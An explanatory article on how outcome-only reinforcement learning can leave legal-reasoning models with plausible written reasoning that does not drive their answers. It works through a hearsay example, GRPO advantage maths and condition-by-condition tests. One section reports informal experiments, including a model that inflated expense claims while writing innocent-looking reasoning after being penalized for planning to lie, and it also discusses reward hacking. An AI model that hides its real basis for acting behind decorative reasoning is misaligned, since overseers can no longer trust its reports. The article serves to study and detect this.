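# How rewarding only correct legal answers can produce reasoning that does not drive them

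## Legal fact patterns, written reasoning and rewards for the right answer

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further for particular uses. Many now use this later training to make models write out their reasoning before they answer, and several research groups have done this for law. Such a model takes a legal question, writes an argument, called the reasoning chain, and ends with a short answer such as "not liable" or "option C".

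A model's written reasoning is much of its appeal to lawyers, because a result without grounds is of little use to a client or a court. But a common way of training these models rewards only the final answer. A model can then come to answer correctly by matching the facts of a new question to similar facts from its training, while the reasoning it writes has no effect on its answer.

### Fact patterns and the form of a legal answer

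Law schools test students with fact patterns. A fact pattern is the set of real or invented facts in a legal question, to which the student must apply a rule. If the question does not name the legal issue, the student has to work it out from the facts, according to Mitchell Hamline law school's handout *IRAC in Detail* (2021).

Students learn to write the answer in four parts: issue, rule, application and conclusion (IRAC). They name the legal question, state the rule with any definitions it needs, apply the rule to the facts, and conclude. Touro Law's *IRAC Writing* recommends this form for essay exams. Pace University calls the third part "application" instead of the common "analysis" because the word better describes what the writer does. This part takes the most work. Two students can quote the same rule and reach the same conclusion even if only one of them shows which fact meets which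 condition of the rule.

In *Unilaw-R1*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on multiple-choice questions in Chinese law. They describe the reasoning they want as a syllogism, which draws a conclusion from a general legal rule and a fact of the case.

### The wet floor

One invented example appears throughout. A customer tells a shop manager, "The floor is wet." A few minutes later another shopper slips in the same aisle and sues the shop. At trial a bystander testifies to the customer's remark, which the shopper's lawyer offers to show that the manager had been warned. The legal question is whether the remark is hearsay.

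Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, reprinted in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013), defines hearsay for United States federal courts. A statement is hearsay if the speaker made it somewhere other than on the witness stand in the current trial and a party offers it "to prove the truth of the matter asserted". The customer's remark meets the first condition because the customer spoke in a shop, but it is not hearsay because it does not meet the second. A manager who heard it was warned, whether or not the customer was right about the floor, and the lawyer can prove that the floor was wet by other means, such as the shopper's own testimony.

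Suppose the lawyer instead offers the same remark to prove that the floor was wet. Its value as evidence now depends on whether the customer saw correctly and reported honestly. Both conditions for hearsay are met, so the remark is hearsay. According to the committee's notes, the difference matters because a witness can err in perception, memory or telling, and cross-examination is the law's main tool for exposing such errors. The other side can't cross-examine an absent customer about the floor, but it can ask the bystander, who is in court, whether anyone really spoke those words.

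Courts have decided cases very close to this one. FindLaw's *Gelpi v. 37th Avenue Realty Corp* reproduces a 2001 New York decision, made under state law, about a shopper who slipped on garlic oil. Before her fall she had heard a customer tell a store employee that a jar of minced garlic was broken or leaking. The trial court rejected her account of the remark as hearsay. The appeal court reversed, because such a remark can show that the store had notice of a danger even if nobody establishes that the remark was accurate. Pauley (2021) reached the same result under the federal rule in *Montanez v. Target Corporation*, about a fall on water in a Target store. The plaintiff said she had overheard one employee scold another for not cleaning up the water. That remark could also be admitted because it came from the defendant's own employee, which is not true of the customer's remark in the invented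 example. The trial judge's error in *Gelpi* shows that the distinction between proving notice and proving the truth of a remark is evidently not trivial.

The example concerns only whether the remark falls within the definition of hearsay. Hearsay can still be admissible, because the general rule excluding it has numerous exceptions. An amendment that Chief Justice Roberts (2026) sent to Congress in April takes effect on 1 December 2026. It rewrites the provision on earlier statements by people who testify at the trial but leaves the two-part definition unchanged.

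### Scoring answers and training on the scores

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model produces responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a numerical reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes responses with high rewards more probable. An outcome-only reward depends on whether the final answer is correct, not on anything in the reasoning chain. Researchers often call this kind of training "reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards" because a program can check the answer against a known solution.

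The best-known example comes from outside law. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to solve problems in mathematics, coding and logic. A fixed template instructed the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward had two equally weighted components, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags, so the content of the reasoning was neither rewarded nor penalized. DeepSeek chose this design because its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover, and because they had seen that using a neural network as a judge invites reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. Others followed because the results were strong, with average accuracy on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics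 competition, rising from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

The update rule behind that result is Group Relative Policy Optimisation, or GRPO, which DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each training question the current model writes a group of G responses. Sampling involves chance, so the chains and the answers differ. DeepSeek drew 64 responses per question in the first paper and 16 in the second, and Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Legal∆*, a study that applies GRPO to Chinese law, drew 6. Each response i receives a reward r_i, and the method turns the rewards into advantages:

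$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

The numerator measures how far a response's reward is above or below its group's average. Dividing by the standard deviation puts groups with wide and narrow spreads of rewards on the same scale. Training then raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers that of responses with negative ones, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025). Clipping limits the size of each step so that a single update doesn't change the model too much.

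Suppose a model writes six responses to the wet-floor question, and four of them end in "not hearsay". With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.67 and the standard deviation 0.47. Each right response gets an advantage of about +0.71 and each wrong one about −1.41. If a share p of the group is right, each right response gets √((1−p)/p), so a right answer counts for more when it is rare. A single right response among six would get +2.24. If all six get the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero and so is the standard deviation. *AgentMath* (2025) adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The advantages are then all zero, so the question contributes nothing to the update through its advantages. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) still uses DeepSeek's original advantage formula.

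When the reward depends only on the outcome, GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. In the wet-floor group, every token of a response that ends in "not hearsay" receives an advantage of +0.71, whether the argument is careful or bad. *DeepSeekMath* also describes process supervision, in which a second model scores each step of the chain and a token's advantage depends on the scores of the steps that end at or after it.

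GRPO accepts any number as the reward r_i, and both legal studies base that number on more than correctness. Cai and colleagues combine a 1-or-0 reward for the answer with a separate reward for the legal quality of the reasoning chain. Dai and colleagues start from the complaint that rewards for correct outputs often overlook the quality and depth of the reasoning. The rest of this section defines the problem more exactly, and the next explains how training on the answer alone produces it.

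### Four properties of a response

A legal response can be good in four different ways, and ordinary talk of "good reasoning" runs them together.

- **Correct answer**: the final answer matches the law.
- **Legal validity**: the reasoning chain states the right rule and applies it correctly to the facts.
- **Causal importance**: the model's answer depends on its reasoning chain, given the question.
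- **Sufficiency**: a reader who sees only the reasoning chain can recover the answer.

Causal importance and sufficiency come from Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, whose experiments use puzzles and mathematics, not legal questions. A chain of reasoning lacks causal importance if, given the question, it makes no difference to the model's answer. It is sufficient if a reader who has the chain needs nothing more from the question. A later section explains how Yu and colleagues score both properties. This section needs only the model's direct answer, which is the answer it gives without its chain.

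The responses in the table are invented. They all answer the first version of the wet-floor question, where the lawyer offers the remark to show a warning and the right answer is "not hearsay".

| Reasoning chain | Final answer | Direct answer | Correct | Valid | Causally important | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hearsay questions call for care. The speaker, the words and the setting all matter." | not hearsay | not hearsay | yes | no | no | no |
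| "An out-of-court remark is hearsay only if a party offers it to prove what it asserts. This lawyer wants to show a warning, and the manager had one even if the customer was mistaken." | not hearsay | not hearsay | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The same words, from a different model | not hearsay | hearsay | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "Only written statements can be hearsay. The customer spoke." | not hearsay | hearsay | yes | no | yes | yes |
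| "Anything said outside the courtroom is hearsay. The customer was in a shop." | hearsay | hearsay | no | no | no | yes |
| "The first impression is a trap here, so reverse it." | hearsay | not hearsay | no | no | yes | no |

The chain about written statements misstates the law, since Rule 801 also covers oral assertions. The model still used it, because its answer was "hearsay" without the chain and changed to the right answer with it. The false rule gave the right answer only by luck, and the same chain leads to the wrong answer in the second version of the question, where the lawyer wants to prove that the floor was wet. A chain's causal importance therefore doesn't show that its reasoning is sound, only that the chain is where to look for the error.

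The chain about everything said outside the courtroom omits the rule's second condition, but it is clear, and readers know which answer to expect. Yu and colleagues call their measure of sufficiency permissive because a chain can pass it without containing every necessary step.

Legal validity is the hardest of the four to find alone, because a chain that states the right rule and applies it fully will normally reveal the answer. It can occur alone when the answer options are lettered. Suppose "not hearsay" is option C, and a model writes the valid chain from the table but prints B, as it would have done with no chain. The answer is wrong, and the chain had no effect on it. Someone who reads only the chain cannot identify a letter, because the chain does not mention the options.

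In the most instructive pair of cases, two models write the same valid chain of reasoning and give the same answer, but only one of them depends on the chain to reach it. Even a marker who is expert in evidence law cannot tell which one by reading. The difference lies in how each model would have answered with a different chain or with none, which has to be tested by experimenting on the model.

In this failure, the model gives a correct answer and a plausible chain of reasoning, but the chain has little causal effect on the answer. A chain that someone could cut or change without changing the answer is decorative reasoning. It may be good law, as in the table, and then a reviewer has every reason to approve it and to trust the model with the next case.

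When the written reasoning does not drive the answer, the answer may come from a shortcut, which links surface features of the facts to an answer without applying the legal rule. If most training questions about a fall in a shop and an earlier complaint had the answer "not hearsay", a model could learn to connect falls and complaints with that answer, and it would go wrong when the lawyer's purpose changed. But the low causal importance of the written reasoning does not prove that the model used a shortcut. The model may have applied the right rule internally before writing anything. Its written argument would then be redundant, but its answer would still change correctly with the lawyer's purpose. Yu and colleagues found puzzle tasks on which cutting the chain of reasoning short left the prediction essentially unchanged, and concluded that the model had in effect settled on its answer before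 the chain began. That result indicates when the model decided, but does not show whether the decision followed the rules of the puzzle. A legal model therefore needs separate tests for whether its right answers rest on the rule and whether its written reasoning drives them.

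## How a reward for the answer alone leaves the reasoning unshaped

An outcome-only reward can influence a reasoning chain only through the answer that follows it. Training therefore makes chains more probable when they lead to right answers more often than others do. But if the model would answer equally well after any chain, the reward does not favor a careful argument over an empty one. A short derivation shows this exactly, using only the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning, so the result applies to legal questions as much as to puzzles.

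### Deriving the pressure on the chain

Let q be a question and t a reasoning chain. The model writes t with probability p(t | q). Let V(q,t) be the chance that the final answer is correct once the model has written t. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward on the question is

$$J(q) = \sum_t p(t \mid q)\, V(q,t)$$

Training moves the model's parameters in the direction that raises J fastest, which is the gradient ∇J. The product rule splits it into two terms:

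$$\nabla J(q) = \underbrace{\sum_t V(q,t)\, \nabla p(t \mid q)}_{\text{chain term}} + \underbrace{\sum_t p(t \mid q)\, \nabla V(q,t)}_{\text{answer term}}$$

The chain term makes some chains more likely and others less likely. The answer term improves the answers the model gives after whatever chain it has written.

Now suppose that the answer does not depend on the chain. V(q,t) is then the same number, V(q), for every chain, and it can move outside the sum:

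$$\sum_t V(q)\, \nabla p(t \mid q) = V(q)\, \nabla \sum_t p(t \mid q) = V(q)\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

When the chain has no causal importance, the chain term vanishes and the model learns only through the answer term. This is because the probabilities of all possible chains add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

If V does vary, the same fact about probabilities allows us to subtract the average, J(q), from every V without changing the result. Since ∇p equals p∇log p, the chain term becomes

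$$\sum_t p(t \mid q)\, \big[V(q,t) - J(q)\big]\, \nabla \log p(t \mid q)$$

The reward therefore raises a chain's probability only if the chain leads to right answers more often than average. The expression has no term for legal validity, which matters only to the extent that valid chains have a higher V than invalid ones.

The text of the chain can still change when the chain term is zero. The same parameters produce both the chain and the answer, so an update that makes "not hearsay" more probable after facts about a shop can also change the words the model writes before the answer. The term is also zero only on average over many samples, and in any one batch some chains will be favored by chance. Finally, the usual form of GRPO includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). That penalty acts directly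 on the reasoning tokens, but it pulls them towards what the reference model would tend to write, whether or not that is legally sound.

Experiments with random rewards suggest that a model can change a lot during training without any guidance from the reward. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reviews reports that Qwen-Math models improved strikingly on the MATH500 mathematics test after training on rewards unrelated to correctness. Some researchers found that the models had probably seen the test problems before and suggested that training brought out memorized solutions. Others attributed the gains to a bias in the clipping that limits each update. Under either explanation, a change in a model's chains of reasoning during training is weak evidence that the reward taught it to reason.

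### Eight responses to one question

GRPO replaces the exact quantities in the derivation with estimates from a small group of responses. If a model writes eight responses to the wet-floor question and all are right, every advantage is 0. Groups with identical rewards are common, and one variant of GRPO discards them, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on errors in automatic scoring.

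If six of eight responses are right, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right response gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73, and every token in a response gets that response's advantage. Suppose also that four of the eight reasoning chains state and apply the hearsay rule and four offer only generalities. The table shows the total advantage for each kind of chain in two invented cases.

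| Does the answer depend on the chain? | Kind of chain | Right | Wrong | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | applies the rule | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| No | generalities | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Yes | applies the rule | 4 | 0 | +2.31 |
| Yes | generalities | 2 | 2 | −2.31 |

When the answer doesn't depend on the chain, each kind of chain comes with a correct answer three times in four on average, and three small rewards exactly cancel one large penalty. Real groups will rarely split so evenly, but the imbalances are random and cancel over many groups. When the answer does depend on the chain, the same reward favors the chains that apply the rule.

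*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to rare wrong answers as well as rare right ones. On an easy question, where seven of eight responses are right, the single wrong one gets −2.65. One proposed variant removes the division, but this also gives less weight to a rare success on a hard question.

Once every response to a question is right, the reward can no longer correct bad reasoning on it. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, observed something close to this in mathematics. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on answers alone and had another model judge the reasoning. After 180 steps, the share of right answers on the easier training questions clustered near 100%, but a substantial fraction of those right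 answers came with flawed reasoning.

### A shortcut against the rule

Suppose a model has two ways to answer hearsay questions and uses each half the time. The first is a shortcut, which is to answer "not hearsay" when a case mentions a fall and an earlier complaint. This is right in 90% of the training cases. In the other 10%, the lawyer offers the complaint to prove that the floor was wet, so the shortcut is wrong. The second way is to write out the rule and follow it. The model is still bad at this and gets 60% of each kind of case right.

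GRPO compares responses to the same question, so each kind of case needs its own calculation. In a large group on an ordinary case, the mean reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, which gives an average advantage of +0.50 for the shortcut and −0.50 for applying the rule. On an exceptional case, the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.46, which gives −0.65 for the shortcut and +0.65 for the rule. Weighting ordinary cases at 90% and exceptional cases at 10% gives an overall average advantage of +0.38 for the shortcut and −0.38 for the rule. Training therefore strengthens the shortcut at first, along with whatever text the model writes before using it.

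A theorem by Wen and colleagues shows why the sign comes out this way. Let α be the chance of a right answer after a correct chain, β the chance after an incorrect one, p_c the share of correct chains and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the expected advantage of a correct chain is

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

Wen and colleagues assume that α is greater than β, because a model trained on a great deal of human writing should reach the right answer more often through sound reasoning than through unsound reasoning. If so, the reward favors correct chains. In the invented example, if we count the text that accompanies the shortcut as incorrect reasoning, ordinary cases have an α of 0.6 and a β of 1, so the reward favors incorrect chains instead. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail and that a misleading correlation in the base model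 could then grow stronger.

Training on the exceptional cases still favors applying the rule. Since a model's behavior can vary with the question, it may learn to apply the rule whenever the lawyer's purpose is to prove what the remark asserts. But it may also learn a second shortcut, answering "hearsay" whenever a question contains a phrase such as "to prove that the floor was wet". Both would score well on similar cases, so researchers have used artificial welfare-benefit cases to test whether a model has learned the rule itself.

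The exceptions also become harder to learn from as the shortcut spreads. If only 5% of responses apply the rule, and 60% of those succeed, a group of eight responses to an exceptional case has about a 22% chance of containing any right answer. In the other 78% of groups, all rewards and advantages are 0. When exactly one response is right, its advantage of +2.65 reinforces it strongly, but this rarely happens.

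Practice may also make the model better at applying the rule, since reasoning with fewer errors leads to the right answer more often. On expected reward alone, applying the rule beats the shortcut once it is right more than 90% of the time. GRPO's division by the standard deviation raises that threshold to about 98% when the two methods are equally common, because it gives more weight to the few remaining errors on ordinary cases. The mix of cases matters more. If exceptions made up half of the training set, the shortcut would be right only half the time, and applying the rule would earn more reward even at 60% accuracy.

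Experiments outside law support the idea that the shortcuts a model learns depend on both their frequency and their reward. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of simple arithmetic problems in which the answer checker was deliberately broken so that it accepted any response with a certain feature. The damage depended on how often the model produced the feature before training, multiplied by the reward gained from using it. When the feature was the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. Accuracy stalled at 64.3% when the feature was the opening word "Certainly". The model did not learn to exploit a feature that the checker accepted only half the time.

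Another study in the survey is closer to the legal problem, because its checker worked as designed. Models had to infer a general rule from labeled examples, but the program checked only the labels they predicted. After training, one model listed labels without finding a rule in up to 74% of the hard tasks. A legal model that predicts outcomes without deriving them from a rule is doing much the same thing.

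### Why legal questions offer shortcuts

Many legal questions have only two possible answers, such as liable or not liable, and exam questions often have four options. A guess is right half the time with two answers and a quarter of the time with four, but almost never when the answer is an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the reward is meant to teach valid reasoning, a right answer from flawed steps is a false positive. In their model of scoring errors, the learning signal is multiplied by one minus the false positive rate minus the false negative rate. When the answer is used to judge whether a chain is valid, this factor equals α − β, the gap in the theorem between how often valid and invalid chains reach the right answer. If valid chains are right 90% of the time and invalid ones amount to guessing, the gap is about 0.9 for open-ended numbers, 0.65 for four options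 and 0.4 for two.

Lucky guesses on their own mostly slow learning, because a model can't learn to repeat them. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which the trainers reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, and the model still reached 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Shortcuts do more harm because they are repeatable. Yu and colleagues preferred puzzles with many possible answers to yes-or-no ones, so their results may understate the problem for legal questions with only two possible answers.

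The simplest shortcut is to exploit uneven base rates. If 85% of the hearsay questions in a training set have the answer "not hearsay", a model can score 85% by always giving that answer. Such a model has the same V after every chain, and the derivation applies to it exactly.

Other shortcuts come from facts that tend to accompany particular charges. If most cases that mention a knife and a missing phone end in a robbery conviction, a model can associate those words with robbery. It will then go wrong when the knife was among the stolen items and nobody used or threatened force. Liang, Ma and Zhu (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Causal Structure Disambiguation and Factor Extraction for Legal Judgment Prediction*, argue that mainstream judgment-prediction systems depend on such statistical links and readily learn ones unrelated to the legal elements of an offense. They cite earlier work in which small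 changes of punctuation altered the predictions of leading models. They also list personal names, place names and template phrases as noise that older methods mistake for legally relevant facts. These legal findings concern classifiers that output a judgment without writing any reasoning, but they show that the shortcuts exist in the data, where a reasoning model trained on the same cases could also find them.

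Published judgments are a source of shortcuts with no close parallel in puzzles. Most research on predicting court decisions takes its facts from the "facts" section of the final judgment. *Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) explains why that section is not a neutral record. Parties dispute the facts and revise their accounts, witnesses change their evidence, and the court decides which version to accept and which facts matter under the rule it has chosen. The judge then writes the summary already knowing the result. In the wet-floor case, a judge who has admitted the remark might write in the facts section that the customer "put the manager on notice". A model could learn to connect that phrase with "not hearsay" without working out what the lawyer was trying to prove.

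Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers and found only 12 that used data suitable for predicting a future decision. They also report that, on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the best model had an F1 score of 0.92 on facts taken from final judgments, but only 0.64 on facts that the court had published soon after receiving the complaint. (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.) Leaked outcomes explain only part of that drop, because early accounts also lack later evidence that may matter. Even so, results of 98% or 99% on facts from judgments are poor evidence that a system can apply law to facts.

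*Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2023) argues that researchers must understand their legal data to know which task they can perform with it. Developers need the same understanding to know what they are rewarding. A developer who turns old judgments into training questions may think a model must apply a rule to earn the reward, when it can instead recognize how judges write up a decision they have already made.

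### Vestigial reasoning

The derivation doesn't explain why a model would keep writing a chain of reasoning it no longer needs. Some AI safety researchers call such text vestigial reasoning, by analogy with organs that have lost their function but remain in the body. This account comes from informal discussion and small experiments, and its proponent acknowledged that parts of it might be wrong.

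Reinforcement learning strengthens everything in a successful response, including text that merely accompanied the success. For example, a model might be learning to approve or deny loans under a hidden rule that favors Canadian applicants. Early in training it approves some Canadians by chance, after writing chains of thought that discuss their jobs or savings. Each success makes both the approval and the chain more likely. The model can then learn the rule by mentioning nationality in its chain and acting on it, or by going straight from the application to the answer. Once the direct route works reliably, the expected reward V is the same after every chain. The model keeps whatever text it was writing at that point, because removing it would earn no extra reward. In an informal test, a model trained this way usually gave the same decisions, with slightly lower accuracy, when the experimenter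 made it answer without a chain.

The account also predicts that training can favor chains that leave out the decisive fact. Suppose the hidden rule is to approve only applicants with negative net income. When a model mentions income in its chain, it will usually apply the more sensible opposite rule and get the answer wrong. Chains that never mention income do better, so training strengthens them. Here the chains do differ in V, and the resulting pressure makes the written reasoning less informative. Similarly, if a model tends to misapply a difficult legal condition whenever it mentions it, an outcome-only reward could favor arguments that omit the condition.

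One critic of the account doubted that ordinary outcome-only training leaves much vestigial text. The critic argued that the known examples came either from testing models on unfamiliar kinds of question or from rewards that also penalized what the model wrote. The proponent replied that in one example, where the prompts contained leaked hints, the model seemed to have been trained and tested in the same setting. Another participant reported an experiment that rewarded a model for obtaining more money through expense claims and penalized it for openly planning to lie in its reasoning. The model wrote innocent-looking reasoning but still inflated its claims, even after the experimenter deleted the reasoning. This is a clear case of an answer that did not depend on the reasoning, but it is a poor example of outcome-only training because the reasoning was also penalized.

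Others suggested that a small length penalty would remove the useless text, and the proponent agreed that it probably would. But the reward would then depend on the chain as well as the answer, so it would no longer be outcome-only. The penalty might also teach the model to compress its reasoning into a form readers can't follow, and it would remove text that may still contain clues to how the model once approached the question.

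The loan and expense tasks are simple enough for a model to do without writing anything down. The account is much less persuasive for tasks that require written reasoning, because a chain of thought that contributes nothing would then lead to wrong answers.

### When a reward for answers does teach reasoning

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a task that requires written steps. The input lists the links of two separate paths in scrambled order, then names a starting point. The model must name the end of the path that contains that point. Under a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer (the type of network behind most current language models) of fixed depth can solve every version of this task in a single step, but a one-layer transformer can solve it by writing down each point along the path.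 V must therefore differ between chains, and the chain term of the gradient is not zero.

A correct answer still doesn't require efficient reasoning. Ran-Milo and colleagues show that a model can earn nearly the full reward even if it moves back and forth along the right path, no matter how long it does so. They also prove that training on answers alone can still lead their simplified model to move steadily forward, provided that it starts out slightly more likely to step forward than back and that the training set includes enough easy examples, which start near the end of the path. With only hard examples, the model's behavior stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with the length of the path.

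They then tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model, to solve systems of arithmetic equations. Training on only the hardest problems gave 52.9% accuracy on new problems of that difficulty. An even mix of easy and hard problems gave 96.2%, and a mix that stopped at two-thirds of the full difficulty still gave 91.6%. On a simpler version of the task, another language model classified 98 of 100 correct solutions as following the natural step-by-step method. The proof covers a single-layer network under idealized training, and the experiments cover one kind of mathematics problem, so the results support the mechanism but don't show how common it is.

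Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model already sometimes produces, so its initial competence matters. *DeepSeekMath* reported that training made the most common answer among a model's samples right more often, but did not raise the chance that at least one sample was right. It concluded that the gain seemed to come from making good responses more frequent, not from new abilities. Wen and colleagues dispute this inference because an untrained model that makes many attempts will sometimes reach the right answer through bad reasoning. When they required both the answer and the reasoning to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead on two recent mathematics competitions even with 1,024 attempts per problem. The advantage was less apparent on easier tests, and the result relies on a language model's judgment of the reasoning. It also doesn't show whether the answers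 depended on the reasoning. Across 40 puzzle tasks, Yu and colleagues found that the more the answer depended on the reasoning before training, the more it tended to do so afterwards.

None of these studies of when answer-only training works used legal questions, and some legal questions probably meet their conditions better than others. A large model may be able to apply the two-part definition of hearsay without writing out any steps, so a reward for the answer would do little to shape its written argument. A dispute with several parties, claims and defenses is more likely to need written steps, because the answer to one issue determines which issue comes next. If the results on easy examples carry over to law, a developer should train on such disputes alongside simpler questions in which only one condition of a rule is in doubt. The simpler questions would also need varied outcomes and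 neutrally written facts, or the model could learn to answer them by a shortcut and then use it on the harder ones.

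## Testing whether right answers rest on the legal rule

Suppose one model answers "not hearsay" whenever a case mentions a fall and an earlier complaint, and another applies the hearsay rule. They will agree on most ordinary cases, so adding more ordinary cases to a test won't tell them apart. The test needs cases where the shortcut and the rule lead to different answers, and a tester usually has to write these because ordinary collections contain few of them.

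### One condition at a time

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, describe a method for this that needs no access to the inside of the model. They compare it to unit testing in software, where a programmer checks one component at a time against outputs known in advance. In practice it takes four steps:

1. Measure accuracy on ordinary cases, and continue only if it is high. A model that fails ordinary cases has a more basic problem.
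2. List the conditions of the rule. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal reasoning tests, defines a rule as a statement of law that sets the conditions necessary or sufficient for some legal outcome, so this step amounts to writing the rule out in full.
3. For each condition, write cases in which all the other conditions are met, so that the outcome depends on that condition alone.
4. Score each condition separately, and look at which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many.

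The definition of hearsay has two conditions, one about where the speaker made the statement and one about what a party offers it to prove. Three versions of the wet-floor case are enough to test both. The table shows the right answers and the answers that two invented shortcuts would give.

| Version | Right answer | Shortcut: a fall and a complaint mean "not hearsay" | Shortcut: words spoken outside court are "hearsay" |
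|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer speaks in the shop; lawyer wants to show a warning | not hearsay | not hearsay | hearsay |
| 2. Customer speaks in the shop; lawyer wants to prove the floor was wet | hearsay | not hearsay | hearsay |
| 3. Customer speaks on the witness stand; lawyer wants to prove the floor was wet | not hearsay | not hearsay | not hearsay |

Versions 1 and 2 are paired cases because they differ in one decisive fact, the lawyer's purpose, and have opposite outcomes. Versions 2 and 3 form a second pair, differing in where the customer spoke. Version 2 belongs to both pairs because it is the only one that meets both conditions for hearsay. If the customer in version 1 had spoken on the witness stand instead, the answer would still be "not hearsay", so pairing that case with version 1 would not test whether the answer rests on the rule.

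Each shortcut gets two of the three versions right, so their accuracy is the same. Scoring by pairs, with credit only when both answers are right, distinguishes them. The first shortcut fails both pairs. The second passes the pair about place but fails the pair about purpose, which shows the tester which condition is missing. A model that always gives the same answer gets one case in each pair right, so it receives no credit under pair scoring. A model that guesses at random gets a quarter of the pairs right on average.

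A phrase such as "to prove that the floor was wet" can give the answer away, so a better pair of questions leaves the model to infer the purpose of a remark about the floor from the dispute. In one version, the shop admits that the floor was wet but denies that anyone warned the manager, so the remark matters as a warning. In the other, the shop admits that the manager heard the remark but denies that the floor was wet, so the remark matters only if it was true. The stated facts must also settle the answer without assumptions that a lawyer would make but a model might not, because otherwise a "wrong" answer may be a defensible reading of an incomplete question.

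A tester should also make some changes that don't matter legally, such as a different aisle or oil instead of water, and check that the answer stays the same. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) uses this kind of test to check whether a model is answering from rote memory, replacing case names and citations but keeping the facts.

Steging and colleagues do not say how to construct the dedicated cases, which is most of the work for a long statute. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) offers a technique that could help. Language models turn a provision of European Union law into several formal maps of its conditions. Where two maps disagree about whether the provision applies, the method finds a minimal set of facts that produces the disagreement, and a language model writes those facts up as a short scenario. The method is meant to compare interpretations of the law, but a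 tester could give it a correct map and a copy with one condition deleted, which would produce a scenario whose outcome depends on that condition.

### Welfare benefits, 1993 and 2021

The idea of testing a network one condition at a time is older than language models. In 1993 Bench-Capon, a researcher in AI and law, invented a benefit that helped elderly people with the cost of visiting a spouse in hospital. Steging and colleagues describe his experiment and repeat it with modern software. An applicant qualified by meeting all six conditions:

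- being of pensionable age, which was 60 for a woman and 65 for a man;
- having paid at least four of the last five contributions;
- being the patient's spouse;
- not being absent from the United Kingdom;
- having capital of no more than £3,000;
- living less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient was an in-patient, or beyond that distance if the patient was an out-patient.

Each applicant's record contained 64 values. Twelve determined whether the applicant met these conditions, and the other 52 had nothing to do with eligibility. The networks were small classifiers that took the 64 values and returned a single number, close to 1 for eligible and close to 0 for ineligible.

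Half of the ordinary cases were eligible. To make an ineligible case, the program chose one condition to fail and filled in the remaining facts at random. Those random facts usually broke several more conditions, so Bench-Capon's ineligible cases failed 4.1 of the six on average. A network could fail to learn two conditions and still reject nearly every ineligible applicant, because most of them also failed a condition it had learned. Bench-Capon showed that four conditions were enough to classify 98.95% of cases correctly.

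The replication's recipe for ordinary cases makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose a network ignores age and distance. It errs on an applicant who was built to fail one of those two only if the applicant happens to pass the other four conditions. The chance of that is 0.19 for contributions, 0.5 each for marriage and absence, and 0.3 for capital, or about 1.4% in all. Such applicants are a sixth of the whole set, so the network would misclassify roughly one case in 400. (The exact figure depends on which conditions a network ignores.)

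Steging and colleagues then tested the networks on harder cases. In the one-failure set, half of the applicants were eligible and the other half failed exactly one condition. In the age and distance sets, applicants met every condition except possibly the one being tested. The table shows rounded accuracy for networks with one hidden layer. Larger networks did about as well.

| Training set | Ordinary cases | One-failure cases | Age test | Distance test |
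|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary cases | 99% | 72% | 52% | 50% |
| 2,400 one-failure cases | 96% | 91% | 86% | 86% |
| 50,000 ordinary cases | over 99% | 81% | 60% | 64% |
| 50,000 one-failure cases | over 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |

The first row shows that the headline accuracy of 99% meant little. Half of the distance cases were eligible, so a network that accepted everyone would score 50%, and Bench-Capon's original networks did accept everyone in his distance cases. A network that scored 72% on the one-failure cases must have wrongly accepted 56% of the ineligible applicants if it accepted all the eligible ones. Such errors are a natural result of the training data. A typical ineligible applicant in that data failed four conditions, so an applicant who failed only one looked much more like the eligible group.

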